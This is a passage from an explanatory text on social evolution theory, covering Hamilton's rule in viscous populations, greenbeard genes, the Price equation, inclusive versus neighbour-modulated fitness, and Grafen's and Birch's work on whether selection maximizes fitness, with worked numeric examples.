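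That conclusion may not hold when the harm is delayed. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024) models organisms that reduce their own fitness to damage an environment that others will live in after them. Dispersal in the model is local, and this spite can evolve without the organisms discriminating between victims, even in local populations of 50.

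### Living and competing with relatives

Neighbours can be genetically similar without being close relatives. Where animals rarely move far, neighbours share ancestors through many long lines of descent that nobody could trace, but a regression on their genotypes would still detect the similarity. In 1964 Hamilton called such populations "viscous" and predicted that helpful behaviour would be most common in the species that move least.

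The prediction leaves out competition. Helping a neighbour have more young does little to spread the altruist's alleles if those young displace her other relatives. In *Altruism in viscous populations*, Taylor (1992) modelled a population divided into patches, each with N breeding females. An altruist gives up c offspring so that the females on her patch, herself included, have b more in total. The mothers die, some of the young leave for distant patches, and the young then on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

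In Taylor's asexual version with five females per patch and 90 per cent of the young staying, the altruist's average relatedness to the young born on her patch, including her own, is 0.568. If c = 1 and b = 4 in some small unit, helping yields a gain of (4 × 0.568) - 1 = 1.27 before counting competition. But helping also produces three extra young. Ninety per cent of them stay and displace other young, 90 per cent of whom were born on the same patch. The resulting loss is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.568 = 1.38, which is more than the gain.

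Taylor proved that the benefit of living among relatives and the cost of competing with them cancel exactly, whatever the patch size or dispersal rate. Altruism spreads only if the altruist's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost (b/N > c, where N is the number of females on the patch). With five females, b must be more than five times c, even if almost all the young stay at home.

Hamilton's rule can still give the right answer, but we need to measure relatedness against the animals that compete locally, as Queller (1994) showed in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations*. In the example, an additional offspring stays on the patch with probability 0.9 and then displaces young whose average relatedness to the altruist is 0.9 × 0.568, or about 0.51, since some of them are immigrants. If it leaves, it displaces strangers, whose relatedness to her is zero. The average over both cases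 is 0.9 × 0.51, or about 0.46. Relative to this baseline, her relatedness to the young born on her patch is (0.568 - 0.46) / (1 - 0.46) = 0.2. One-fifth of these young are her own offspring, and they account for all of this relatedness.

The cancellation depends on Taylor's assumptions about when animals help and how they disperse. He noted that if siblings and their neighbours help one another just before leaving, the condition is still b/N > c, but many more individuals share the benefit. A helper's own share can then be much smaller than her cost, so real altruism can evolve.

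Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, modelled animals that can adjust their dispersal to crowding. They found that selection favours leaving crowded patches more often, so the additional survivors produced by altruism move away instead of competing with relatives. With five breeders per patch and a 40 per cent chance of dying on the journey, their formula implies that altruism spreads if the benefit exceeds about 2.7 times the cost. With a fixed rate of dispersal, the benefit would have to exceed five times the cost. In their simulations, too, altruism evolved more easily when fewer animals dispersed. Hamilton's prediction therefore holds under some plausible conditions, but high relatedness among neighbours is not enough to establish it.

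### Green beards

Relatedness can be high even between animals with no recent common ancestor. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker, lets them recognize the marker in others, and makes them help those that have it. Dawkins later used a green beard as the marker, and biologists now call such genes "greenbeards."

If all carriers have green beards and help only each other, r is one for the greenbeard gene, so selection favours helping whenever b > c. Gardner and West point out that the regression must include only the animals that receive help. If it included everyone a carrier met in a well-mixed population, r would be zero and Hamilton's rule would seem to fail.

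Real greenbeard genes exist, mostly in microbes. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* that carry the csa gene stick together and form a fruiting body, leaving out cells without it. But an allele that produces the beard without the altruism receives help without giving any, and can replace the original. Gardner, in *The greenbeard effect*, gives these "falsebeards" as the main reason to expect greenbeard genes to be rare.

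Matching on a trait affected by many genes doesn't solve the problem of limited genetic similarity, because relatedness at each gene falls as the number of genes rises. Grafen considers unrelated individuals that associate with others who have exactly the same value of a trait influenced equally by n genes. For individuals one standard deviation from the average, relatedness at each of these genes is 1/n, so it is one for a single gene and 0.1 for each of ten genes. At unlinked genes that don't affect the trait, relatedness is zero.

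### Different values in one genome

Even ordinary siblings can have different relatednesses for different genes, because some parts of the genome have their own pattern of inheritance. Autosomes are the chromosomes other than X and Y, and mitochondria are structures in the cell with a small genome inherited from the mother. For full siblings in humans, Grafen gives these values, with the actor named first:

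| Siblings | Autosomal genes | X-linked genes | Y-linked genes | Mitochondrial genes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sister to sister | 1/2 | 3/4 | undefined | 1 |
| Sister to brother | 1/2 | 1/4 | undefined | 1 |
| Brother to sister | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Brother to brother | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Sisters always inherit the same X chromosome from their father, who has only one, and have a one-half chance of sharing any given X-linked gene from their mother, so their relatedness for X-linked genes averages 3/4. Between brothers and sisters, Grafen's X-linked values also account for the number of copies each sibling carries. The plain regression slope from sister to brother is 1/2, but he has one X to her two, which halves the weight to 1/4. From brother to sister, the slope is 1/4, and the same difference in copies doubles the weight to 1/2.

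These differences can put genes in conflict. Suppose a woman could give up one child so that her full sister had 1.6 more. For her autosomal genes, 1.6 × 1/2 = 0.8, which is less than the one child given up, so selection opposes the sacrifice. For her X-linked genes, 1.6 × 3/4 = 1.2, so selection favours the sacrifice, as it does for her mitochondrial genes. Helping a brother have children wouldn't spread her mitochondrial genes, despite a relatedness of one, because men don't pass them on.

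Grafen calls a set of genes with the same pattern of inheritance and the same relatednesses a "p-family". Each p-family has its own maximand, the quantity that selection on those genes tends to maximize. He expects human behaviour to follow the autosomes' maximand because the autosomes contain most of the genes. Complex adaptations require changes in many genes, and a large p-family has more opportunities to produce them. Selection can also favour genes in one p-family that suppress the effects of another.

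An animal's two copies of the same autosomal gene can also differ in relatedness. For half-siblings who share only a mother, relatedness is 1/2 for the copy inherited from her and zero for the copy inherited from the father. Usually this makes no difference to behaviour, and the average of 1/4 applies. But in genomic imprinting, a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from, so selection can favour genes that promote more help to these half-siblings when inherited from the mother than when inherited from the father.

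A greenbeard gene creates high relatedness only at its own location and at genes closely associated with it. Gardner notes that suppressing the beard also means losing the help it attracts, which weakens the common assumption among biologists that selection on the rest of the genome would suppress the gene. The conflict between the gene and the rest of the genome is clearer when neighbours are close kin, since selection on other genes can then favour helping relatives that lack the beard.

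The regression definition of relatedness doesn't require common ancestry, but Grafen considers common ancestry the most likely basis for complex social adaptations because it gives roughly the same relatedness across all the autosomes. An organism can be selected to maximize a single quantity only to the extent that most of its genes have the same relatedness to the individuals it affects.

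## Counting effects by actor or by recipient

When one organism helps another, a biologist can count the extra offspring under the recipient, who produces them, or under the actor, whose behaviour caused them. Neighbour-modulated fitness counts them under the recipient, so it is an individual's own reproduction, including any gains or losses caused by others' behaviour. Inclusive fitness counts them under the actor, so it includes the individual's effects on its neighbours' reproduction and leaves out their effects on its own.

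Hamilton set out both methods in 1964. He first counted effects by recipient, which he found "rather unwieldy". To work out how much help the carriers of an allele get from a relative, he needed the probability of each genotype the relative might have, which depends on two measures of kinship and on the allele's frequency. When he instead credited every effect to the individual that caused it, he needed only the single number r.

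### One population counted both ways

In the earlier population, half the organisms are altruists, r is 0.5, the benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1. Suppose it has sixteen members in eight pairs: three pairs of altruists, three selfish pairs and two mixed pairs. Three-quarters of the altruists then have an altruistic partner, compared with one-quarter of the selfish organisms.

If we count effects by recipient, the average altruist gains 0.75 × 3 - 1 = 1.25 offspring and the average selfish organism gains 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the average altruist gains 0.5 more.

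When we count by actor, each altruist gives up one offspring and its partner has three more, so the altruist's effect is (0.5 × 3) - 1 = 0.5. A selfish organism has no effect on anyone, so it scores zero. The altruists are again ahead by 0.5.

The eight altruists give away 24 offspring in total, 18 to altruists and 6 to selfish organisms, so altruists receive 12 more than selfish organisms do. In the recipient's account, this advantage is the difference between what the two types receive, while in the actor's account it is the 24 offspring the altruists give multiplied by r, which is 1/2 here.

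### The Price equation

A general proof that the two accounts agree needs a formula for evolutionary change that doesn't depend on any particular kind of interaction. Price (1970), then at the Galton Laboratory in London, supplied one. Give each individual a score g, the frequency of the allele in its own genotype, and let w be its number of offspring. Then

w̄ × Δḡ = Cov(w, g) + E(w × d)

where a bar means the population average, Δḡ is the change in the allele's frequency over one generation, E means "the average of", and d is the difference between a parent's score and the average score it passes on.

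Each parent contributes w offspring with an average score of g + d, so the next generation's average is E(w × (g + d)) / w̄. Subtracting the old average, ḡ, and multiplying by w̄ leaves E(w × g) - w̄ḡ + E(w × d). The first two terms are the covariance of w and g.

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, and the last term is the part due to transmission. If each parent passes on its alleles fairly, the transmission term averages zero. In the example above, if each individual has one offspring before any help, the covariance is 0.125. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 2 gives 0.0625, the same rise in the altruists' share as before.

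The derivation isn't specific to genes. Price pointed out that if students' chances of completing a course vary with their IQ, the same formula gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start and those who finish. He thought recognizing the covariance was "of no advantage for numerical calculation" but a great help in reasoning about evolution.

Some critics have dismissed the Price equation as a tautology because it is true of any population. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replies that he had called it a "mathematical tautology" himself, meaning that it expresses one quantity in two equivalent forms, and that much of mathematics consists of such equivalences. The critics are right that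 the equation can't be used to predict anything without the fitnesses, but an identity is what one needs to show that two ways of adding up the same effects must agree.

### From effects suffered to effects caused

In 1970, Hamilton used Price's equation to argue that counting effects by actor and by recipient agree. He described the procedure as a "statistical reassociation" of effects with the individuals that cause them. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, takes this phrase as the key to Hamilton's approach. Grafen later gave a fuller version of the argument, which is easiest to follow with one type of social partner.

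Let b_ij be the number of offspring that individual i's behaviour adds to individual j's total, so that b_ii is i's effect on itself. Each individual's fitness is one plus all the effects on it. With fair transmission, the Price equation for N individuals becomes

N × w̄ × Δḡ = Σ_j (g_j - ḡ) Σ_i b_ij

In the recipient's account, we add up everyone's effects on each individual's number of offspring and multiply by how far that individual's genotype is above or below the average. In the population of sixteen, altruists are 0.5 above the average and gain 18 - 8 = 10 offspring between them, which contributes 5. Selfish organisms are 0.5 below the average and gain 6 between them, which contributes -3. The total is 2.

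Grafen then changes the order of addition, taking each actor in turn and adding up what it does to itself and to others:

Σ_i (g_i - ḡ) b_ii + Σ_i Σ_j≠i (g_j - ḡ) b_ij

The altruists' costs now contribute -4 and their help contributes 6, so the total is still 2. We have only added up the same table by columns instead of rows. The second sum multiplies each benefit by the recipient's genotype rather than the actor's, so it isn't inclusive fitness yet.

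Grafen's last step is to replace the recipient's deviation from the average with r times the actor's deviation, and to collect the resulting errors in a separate term:

Σ_i (g_i - ḡ)(b_ii + r Σ_j≠i b_ij) + Σ_i Σ_j≠i [(g_j - ḡ) - r(g_i - ḡ)] b_ij

The expression b_ii + r Σ b_ij is the inclusive fitness effect, which is rb - c in the simplest case. Grafen calls the final sum the Hamilton residual. The whole formula holds for any r, but inclusive fitness gives the right direction of change only if the residual is zero or very small.

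With r = 0.5, the formula treats an altruist's partner as 0.25 above the average, but six of the eight partners are 0.5 above it and two are 0.5 below. Each of the six receives three offspring and adds 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to the residual, while each of the two subtracts 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. These contributions sum to zero, so the formula is correct for the population as a whole even though it is wrong for every pair.

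Animals interact with several types of partner, such as siblings, cousins and neighbours. Grafen calls these "roles" and gives each its own relatedness and its own part of the residual. A researcher who knew every genotype and every interaction could choose each r to make the residual exactly zero, though the values of r might differ from gene to gene. Pedigree relatedness requires much less information, but it makes the residual zero only on average, and only under weak selection.

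Occasionally no value of r will work. Suppose animals help a red-haired sibling if they have one and any sibling otherwise, and these actors carry the red-hair allele exactly as often as the population does. The allele spreads because its carriers get more help. But the actors' deviation from the average allele frequency is zero and the recipients' is not, so multiplying the actors' deviation by r can't give the recipients' deviation. Grafen expects this to matter only in peculiar cases.

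### What the swap assumes

Besides fair transmission, the argument assumes additivity and actor's control. Additivity lets us write an individual's fitness as a sum of separate effects, each caused by one actor. Actor's control means that the size of an effect depends only on the actor's phenotype. Birch (2016), in *Hamilton's Two Conceptions of Social Fitness*, shows that Hamilton's 1970 argument needed both assumptions, though Hamilton stated neither.

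Birch's example of a failure of actor's control is an animal whose alarm calls show predators where it is, so that it benefits less when others call. In an invented case using the same population of sixteen, a call costs the caller one offspring and is worth three to a silent partner but only two to a partner that also calls. Callers gain 0.75 × 2 - 1 = 0.5 and silent animals gain 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so selection removes calling. When effects are counted by actor, the average call is worth 2.25 offspring to its recipient. Multiplying this by the relatedness of 0.5 and subtracting the cost gives 0.125, which wrongly predicts that calling will spread.

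Grafen's formula for relatedness, which gives more weight to recipients that gain more, would lower r to one-third and give the correct answer of -0.25. But r would then reflect the callers' difficulty in using help as well as their genetic similarity to their partners. A biologist who took r from a family tree would still get the wrong answer.

### Whether to leave home

Wild and West apply the actor's account to young animals that either stay in the group where they were born or leave for another. The population is asexual. Each young animal leaves with probability z, and a fraction μ of those that leave die on the way. The animals then in each group compete for a fixed number of breeding places.

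Suppose half the young leave and one-fifth of these die, so z = 0.5 and μ = 0.2. For every 100 young born in a group, 50 stay and 40 arrive from elsewhere, which makes 90 competitors. If average fitness is one, an animal that survives to compete has 1/0.9 = 1.11 offspring on average.

Now imagine that one animal was going to stay but leaves instead. Its own expectation falls from 1.11 to 0.8 × 1.11 = 0.89, a loss of 0.22. Its departure frees 1.11 offspring's worth of success for the remaining competitors, of whom five-ninths were born in the group, so these natives gain 0.62. The animal also takes success from competitors in its new group, but it is unrelated to them. Selection therefore favours more dispersal when

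0.62r - 0.22 > 0

or, without rounding, when r exceeds 0.36.

Relatedness in turn depends on the number of parents in each group. At this rate of dispersal, r is about 0.42 with three parents, and selection favours more dispersal. With four parents, r is about 0.33 and selection favours less. If each site has room for only one parent, all the young born there are clones and r is one. The condition then balances when z = 1/(1 + μ), so slightly more than half the young should leave even if nine in ten migrants die.

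To check the threshold by the recipient's account, we write down the fitness of an animal that leaves with probability x, born in a group whose young leave with average probability y:

w = (1 - x) / (1 - y + z(1 - μ)) + x(1 - μ) / (1 - μz)

The first term is an animal's success if it stays, which improves when more of its groupmates leave. The second is its success if it leaves. Suppose a mutant leaves with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. If r is 0.5, its groupmates leave with probability 0.505 on average, and the mutant's fitness is 1.0008, so it spreads. If r is 0.2, the groupmates' average is 0.502 and the mutant's fitness is 0.9990, so it dies out. Differentiating w with respect to x and y gives the same -0.22 and 0.62 as before. Here the 0.62 measures what an animal gains when its groupmates leave, and r measures how much more likely they are to leave if the animal is a mutant.

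### Why modellers often count by recipient

Counting effects by recipient, which modellers usually call "direct fitness", makes building a model a standard procedure. In *How to make a kin selection model*, Taylor and Frank (1996) recommended writing an individual's fitness as a function of its own and its neighbours' behaviour, then differentiating. Because the method assumes small effects, only the neighbours' average behaviour matters, and modellers don't need the full list of possible genotypes that had troubled Hamilton.

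To count effects by actor, the modeller has to find everyone the behaviour affects, including competitors that lose a breeding place to the extra young. Taylor, Wild and Gardner (2007), in *Direct fitness or inclusive fitness*, show that the two methods differ only in how they index the same effects, but they warn that verbal arguments about who displaces whom "can in fact be tricky". A fitness function like the one above already has the competition in its denominator. Counting by recipient also covers some cases that the usual count by actor can't, such as a parasite whose reproduction depends partly on its host's response. The host is then an actor but not a recipient, because the model tracks only the parasite's genes.

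Hamilton himself never used inclusive fitness to calculate which trait selection would favour. According to Frank, who took Hamilton's graduate seminar in 1979, Hamilton solved his models of sex ratios and dispersal with population genetics or game theory, then interpreted the answers in terms of kinship. Frank did the same with fig wasps. The genetic calculations were "horrendously complex", but the results had simple explanations. For instance, an extra son is worth less to a mother the more closely she is related to the males he competes with.

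Most biologists still think in terms of the actor, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. They usually describe a social behaviour by its effects, and it is natural to ask what an animal achieves by it.

### Why only the actor's account could describe a goal

An altruist in the population of sixteen has an average neighbour-modulated fitness of 2.25. If one altruist alone stopped helping, its partner would behave as before and the altruist's fitness would rise to 3.25. Every altruist could therefore increase its neighbour-modulated fitness by becoming selfish, even though altruism is spreading. However, an altruist that stopped helping would gain one offspring but lose credit for 1.5, so its inclusive fitness is higher if it keeps helping.

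An organism can adjust the effects it causes, but it can't choose to have had a more helpful partner. Birch argues that this is why inclusive fitness can serve as the goal in an "individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy". We can put ourselves in the actor's position and ask what it should do to maximize its inclusive fitness. With neighbour-modulated fitness, we can only ask which genotypes tend to be associated with good outcomes.

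An organism doesn't control everything in the formula for its inclusive fitness. It can't change r or the average level of competition, but it can still do better or worse at given values of r, b and c. Wild and West use "full control" to mean control over whatever isn't a fixed feature of the population.

Birch also connects the two accounts to the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection for a property and selection of it. There is selection for a property if it causes success, but only selection of it if it merely accompanies the cause. If we count effects by recipient, an altruist succeeds because its neighbours help it, and its own altruism merely tends to go with having such neighbours. If we count them by actor, the altruism itself adds to the altruist's fitness, so we can call it an adaptation.

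In *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, Birch (2019) distinguishes using a fitness concept to predict how gene frequencies will change from using it to judge whether a change in a trait is an improvement. Neighbour-modulated fitness is often better for prediction, but by that measure an altruist that became selfish would have improved, even where selection favours altruism. Birch doubts that organisms maximize inclusive fitness in general, but holds that social traits can evolve because they contribute to it.

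## What it can mean to say that selection maximizes something

When population geneticists deny that selection maximizes fitness, they usually mean that a population's mean fitness does not always rise. Behavioural ecologists who say that selection maximizes fitness usually mean that each animal does as well as it can in its circumstances. Both can be right, because mean fitness can be low even when every animal is doing as well as it can.

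### Rising mean fitness

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement across a landscape. Each location is a set of allele frequencies, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, though perhaps not the highest one. According to *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch 2015), this picture is accurate for a single gene if animals mate at random, genotypes differ only in their chance of survival, and those chances don't depend on how common each genotype is. If any of these conditions fails, mean fitness is not guaranteed to rise or to end at a peak.

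The statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that selection does not always maximize mean fitness when two genes are involved. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin 1973) lists his three results: mean fitness depends on more than the allele frequencies, a population can stop changing at a point that is not a peak of mean fitness, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next. Part of the reason is recombination, which shuffles the parents' alleles into new combinations in their offspring.

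A hypothetical example with one copy of each gene per organism shows how this happens. Suppose organisms with matched alleles (AB or ab) have a fitness of 1, and those with mismatched alleles (Ab or aB) have a fitness of 0.6. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If these organisms mate at random and the two genes pass to offspring independently, a quarter of the offspring are mismatched and mean fitness falls to 0.9. The allele frequencies have not changed, so the population is at the same place on Wright's map but at a lower height. Selection then removes some of the mismatched organisms, but recombination produces more, and mean fitness falls to 0.87 and then 0.85 over the next two generations.

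Mean fitness can also fall when the value of a behaviour depends on how common it is, which geneticists call frequency dependence. In the altruism game described earlier, the selfish animal in a mixed pair has 20 offspring and the altruist has none. With random pairing, mean fitness falls in every generation as selfish animals spread, from 11 when all are altruists towards 5 when none are, which is the lowest value possible for any mixture of the two types. Birch stresses that selection alone has brought this population to rest in a valley of mean fitness, rather than merely leaving it short of the highest peak.

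### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" seems to rule these examples out. It states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the "genetic variance in fitness", and since a variance can't be negative, this appeared to guarantee that mean fitness never falls. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank 2011), "essentially everyone" took the theorem as a claim about the long-term course of evolution, and many concluded that it was at best an approximation. But Fisher insisted that it was exact, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

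Price (1972) found a way to reconcile these statements. He divided the change in mean fitness into a part due to natural selection and a part due to changes in the environment, and argued that Fisher's theorem concerned only the part due to selection. To calculate it, we first find each allele's average effect, which is roughly the difference that one more copy makes to fitness in the current population. We then ask how much mean fitness would change if selection altered the allele frequencies but the average effects stayed the same. For a population with separate generations, Birch gives the answer as

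partial change in mean fitness = V_A / w̄

where w̄ is mean fitness and V_A is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that the average effects account for.

The altruism game shows how the theorem can hold while mean fitness falls. Suppose the animals reproduce asexually and half are altruists. Altruists average 5.5 offspring and selfish animals 12.5, so the mean is 9. Each type is 3.5 away from the mean, so the genetic variance is 3.5² = 12.25 and the partial change is 12.25 / 9 = 1.36. In the next generation only 30.6 per cent are altruists. If the two types still averaged 5.5 and 12.5 offspring, mean fitness would rise by 1.36 to 10.36, as the theorem requires. But with fewer altruists, animals of both types receive less help, and the actual mean is 7.68. The loss of help lowers mean fitness by 2.68, so the net change is a fall of 1.32.

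The mathematician Warren Ewens published a full proof of the theorem on this reading in 1989. Grafen (2008) points out in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* that the change of opinion can be seen in Ewens's own textbook. In the 1979 edition, Ewens took the theorem to be that mean fitness never decreases, and denied it. In the 2004 edition, he accepted the theorem and called the older claim the "mean fitness increase theorem", which holds only in special circumstances.

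Theorists still disagree about whether the partial change is the whole effect of natural selection. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) attributes to Fisher the view that selection directly causes the change in gene frequencies, while a change in context causes the change in average effects. This view requires a very broad sense of Price's "environment", one that includes the other genes in the population. Birch objects that selection often changes the average effects itself, by changing how common the alleles are. The example supports him. Help becomes scarcer only because selection favours selfish animals, so it is hard to see what other than selection could have caused the fall in mean fitness.

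The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the partial change is the effect of selection "in a constant environment". Birch replies that when average effects depend on gene frequencies, selection can't act without changing the environment in this broad sense, so the condition is never met. In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, Grafen (2002) argues that Fisher was right to focus on the partial change because selection tends to improve design and the rest of the change does not. But he concedes that the theorem doesn't guarantee that any one character will increase for more than one generation, because the average effects may be different in the next. The partial change gives us no reason to expect mean fitness to reach a peak, whether or not it should be called "natural selection".

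### Individuals that do as well as they can

Grafen argues that biologists never needed mean fitness to rise. What they have in mind is better expressed by an optimization program, a formal statement of a choice:

choose φ from the set Φ to make f(φ) as large as possible

Here Φ is the set of strategies open to an individual, φ is one of them, and f is the maximand. Suppose a bird can lay three, four, five or six eggs, and each egg has a 90, 80, 70 or 50 per cent chance, respectively, of producing an adult. These clutches yield 2.7, 3.2, 3.5 and 3.0 adult offspring on average, so the solution is five eggs. The program only states the problem, so writing it down does not imply that real birds lay five.

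To write the claim that selection maximizes mean fitness as an optimization program, we would have to treat the population's genotype frequencies as the thing being chosen, and no animal has those among its options. An animal's options are traits such as its height, the shape of its eyes or its choice of mate, within the limits of its body and the information it has. Grafen concludes that the cases in which mean fitness falls are irrelevant to fitness maximization as field biologists understand it. He seems right about what they mean, but this doesn't show that animals solve their optimization programs.

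When animals interact, the best strategy may depend on what others do. A best response is a strategy that no alternative beats, given the others' behaviour. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, define a Nash equilibrium as a situation in which no individual can do better by changing its strategy alone, which means everyone's strategy is a best response. In the altruism game, selfishness is the best response to either type of partner, so a wholly selfish population is at a Nash equilibrium even though its mean fitness is as low as possible.

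In other games, no strategy is best against every opponent. Suppose pairs of animals contest food worth two extra offspring. A fighter takes all of it from an animal that yields, and two yielders get one offspring's worth each. Two fighters injure each other, and each ends up with one fewer offspring than without the contest. An animal does best by fighting a yielder and yielding to a fighter. If half the animals fight, both strategies gain an average of half an offspring, so no animal can do better by switching. They would all gain twice as much if everyone yielded, but then any one of them could do better by fighting.

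To find out whether an established behaviour will last, a biologist therefore has to test rare alternatives against a population that already behaves that way. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* describes a stable strategy as "the best-spreading mutant against itself". This condition is slightly stricter than a Nash equilibrium, which allows a mutant to do equally well and so persist. When relatives interact, the quantity proposed to be maximized is inclusive fitness.

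### Which maximization claims survive

In two papers, Birch separates claims about mean fitness from claims about individuals, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about the direction in which it moves. This gives four varieties of fitness maximization, which he labels MAX-A to MAX-D:

| | At equilibrium | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is stable exactly when its mean fitness is at a peak | MAX-B: selection reliably raises mean fitness |
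| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is stable exactly when every organism has the best available phenotype | MAX-D: selection reliably moves the population towards a point where every organism has the best available phenotype |

Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of the four implies any of the others. Sickle-cell anaemia shows that maximizing mean fitness doesn't give every individual the fittest phenotype. People with two copies of the sickle-cell allele have the disease, those with one copy are resistant to malaria, and those with none are vulnerable to it. Suppose that where malaria is common, their fitnesses are 0, 1 and 0.8 respectively. With random mating, the allele settles at a frequency of one-sixth. Mean fitness is then 0.83, higher than at any other frequency, so the population is at one of Wright's peaks. But only 28 per cent of children are born with the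 fittest phenotype, while about 69 per cent are vulnerable to malaria and 3 per cent have the disease. Selection can't make everyone resistant using this allele, because two resistant parents pass resistance to only half their children on average.

Sickle-cell anaemia is therefore consistent with the claim that stable populations are at a peak of mean fitness, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every organism in them has the best available phenotype.

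In 1996 the biologist Peter Hammerstein offered a way round this problem. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop, because a mutation that gave resistance without ever causing anaemia would spread. Hammerstein argued that the final stop, which no feasible mutant can disturb, must be a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts that this rescues the individual claim about equilibrium, as long as "stable" means stable in the very long run. Whether a real population gets that far depends on whether the right mutations arise before the environment changes. Grafen defends a similar claim by defining equilibrium in another way, using theorems that assume no mutation.

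Hammerstein's argument doesn't establish that selection reliably moves populations towards the best phenotype. In some populations, three strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so each can replace another without the animals ever getting closer to an optimum. Birch concludes that we can't determine from theory alone how common such cases are. The two claims about mean fitness are less defensible because they hold only in restricted models. The individual claim about equilibrium is therefore the most defensible of the four, with the qualification about long-run stability.

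Field biologists can rarely check whether that qualification is met, so they usually assume that the genetic details won't matter. Grafen named this assumption the "phenotypic gambit" in 1984. Birch considers it a good way to generate hypotheses but not a justification for believing them. He also suggests that if a trait turns out to be close to the best available, the special conditions that allow selection to maximize fitness may have existed in that species' past, and biologists can look for independent evidence that they did.

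### What "as if" means

None of these claims requires an animal to want anything. Lehmann and colleagues quote Richard Dawkins's remark that individuals "behave as if maximizing something" without consciously striving to. A plant can fit this description as well as a monkey. *The purpose of adaptation* uses "as if" in a weaker sense, in which organisms appear to have fitness as their purpose but need not achieve it perfectly.

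An as-if claim would be empty if we could choose the maximand after seeing the behaviour, since any behaviour maximizes something. A biologist has to specify the maximand and the set of strategies first, and then check whether organisms do what the optimization program predicts, preferably in more than one situation.

Whether an organism counts as maximizing something can depend on the strategy set, the options it is assumed to choose from. Lehmann and colleagues point out that biologists often leave it unclear whether these options are single actions or rules for deciding how to act. A bird that feeds a cuckoo chick has not chosen the best action. But suppose cuckoos lay in 5 per cent of nests, and a bird that feeds every chick in its nest raises four young in a normal nest and none in a nest with a cuckoo, for an average of 3.8. A bird that throws out suspicious chicks might save two young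 when there is a cuckoo, but lose 0.2 of its own through mistakes when there isn't, for an average of 3.71. Feeding every chick is the better of these two rules, so a bird that follows it acts as if maximizing over rules, even when it is raising a cuckoo.

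## Grafen's proof that organisms at equilibrium maximize inclusive fitness

In 2006 Grafen proved that, under certain assumptions, every organism in a population acts so as to maximize its inclusive fitness if selection is not changing any gene's frequency and could not favour any feasible mutant. This result extends the claim about individuals at equilibrium, the most defensible of the four that Birch distinguished, to organisms that affect one another's reproduction.

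The proof is part of the formal Darwinism project, a series of papers that Grafen began in 1999. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Alan Grafen, FRS*, the project attempts to justify the concept of fitness optimization with the mathematics of population genetics. Field biologists ask what an animal's behaviour is for, but population geneticists describe changes in gene frequencies with equations that don't refer to purpose. Grafen wanted to establish how far those equations justify the field biologists' question.

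In Grafen's view, Hamilton had essentially shown that genes associated with higher inclusive fitness become more common. But a biologist who applies Hamilton's rule to one behaviour at a time can't tell whether all of an animal's behaviours serve the same end, because each might involve different relatednesses. Grafen's proof covers everything an animal does. It applies to one p-family at a time, which is a set of genes with the same pattern of inheritance and the same relatednesses. It shows that selection on all the genes in a p-family favours maximizing the same quantity.

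### The optimization program

The program has a single decision-taker, an imaginary organism that may find itself in any of several situations. A situation, s, includes everything that chance decides, such as the weather, the whereabouts of predators and which alleles go into which egg. Each situation has a probability, τ_s. A strategy, a, is a complete rule that specifies what to do in every decision the organism might face, and B is the set of feasible strategies. The program is

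choose a from B to make F(a) as large as possible

where F is the "expected relative inclusive fitness effect". In simplified notation,

F(a) = Σ_s τ_s × (effect on own offspring + Σ r × effect on others' offspring) / w̄_s

The expression in brackets is the inclusive fitness effect in situation s, with one value of r for each kind of relative or neighbour. Grafen divides it by w̄_s, the population's average number of offspring in that situation, and averages over all situations. The formula leaves out the offspring the organism would have had anyway, because their number is the same for every strategy.

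The division by w̄_s can change which strategy is best. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the average individual has 2 offspring in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one. A certain strategy gains 0.4 of an offspring in good years and loses 0.2 in bad years, so it raises the average number of offspring by 0.1. But each offspring makes up a smaller share of the next generation in a good year, when there are more of them. The expected relative effect is

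(0.5 × 0.4 / 2) - (0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5) = 0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1

and selection opposes the strategy. Biologists had long argued over whether organisms in a variable environment maximize the arithmetic mean of fitness or the geometric mean, which penalizes variation. On Grafen's account it is the arithmetic mean, as long as one first divides each outcome by the population average for that situation. Variation in relative fitness then has no effect on which strategy selection favours.

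### Eating or hiding

Grafen illustrates the program with an animal that must choose between eating and hiding. The example includes no relatives, so only the animal's own reproduction counts. Eating gives a payoff of 1.05 when a predator is far away. When the predator is near, it kills one in five animals that eat, which reduces the average payoff of eating to 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84. Hiding is always safe, but the animal misses a meal, so its payoff is 0.90.

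If the predator is near with probability q, eating yields 1.05 - 0.21q on average. The animal should hide when this is less than 0.90, which happens when q is more than 0.15 / 0.21, or about 0.714.

Reeds nearby may rustle loudly or quietly, which gives the animal a clue. Grafen leaves the probabilities as symbols, but suppose they are as follows:

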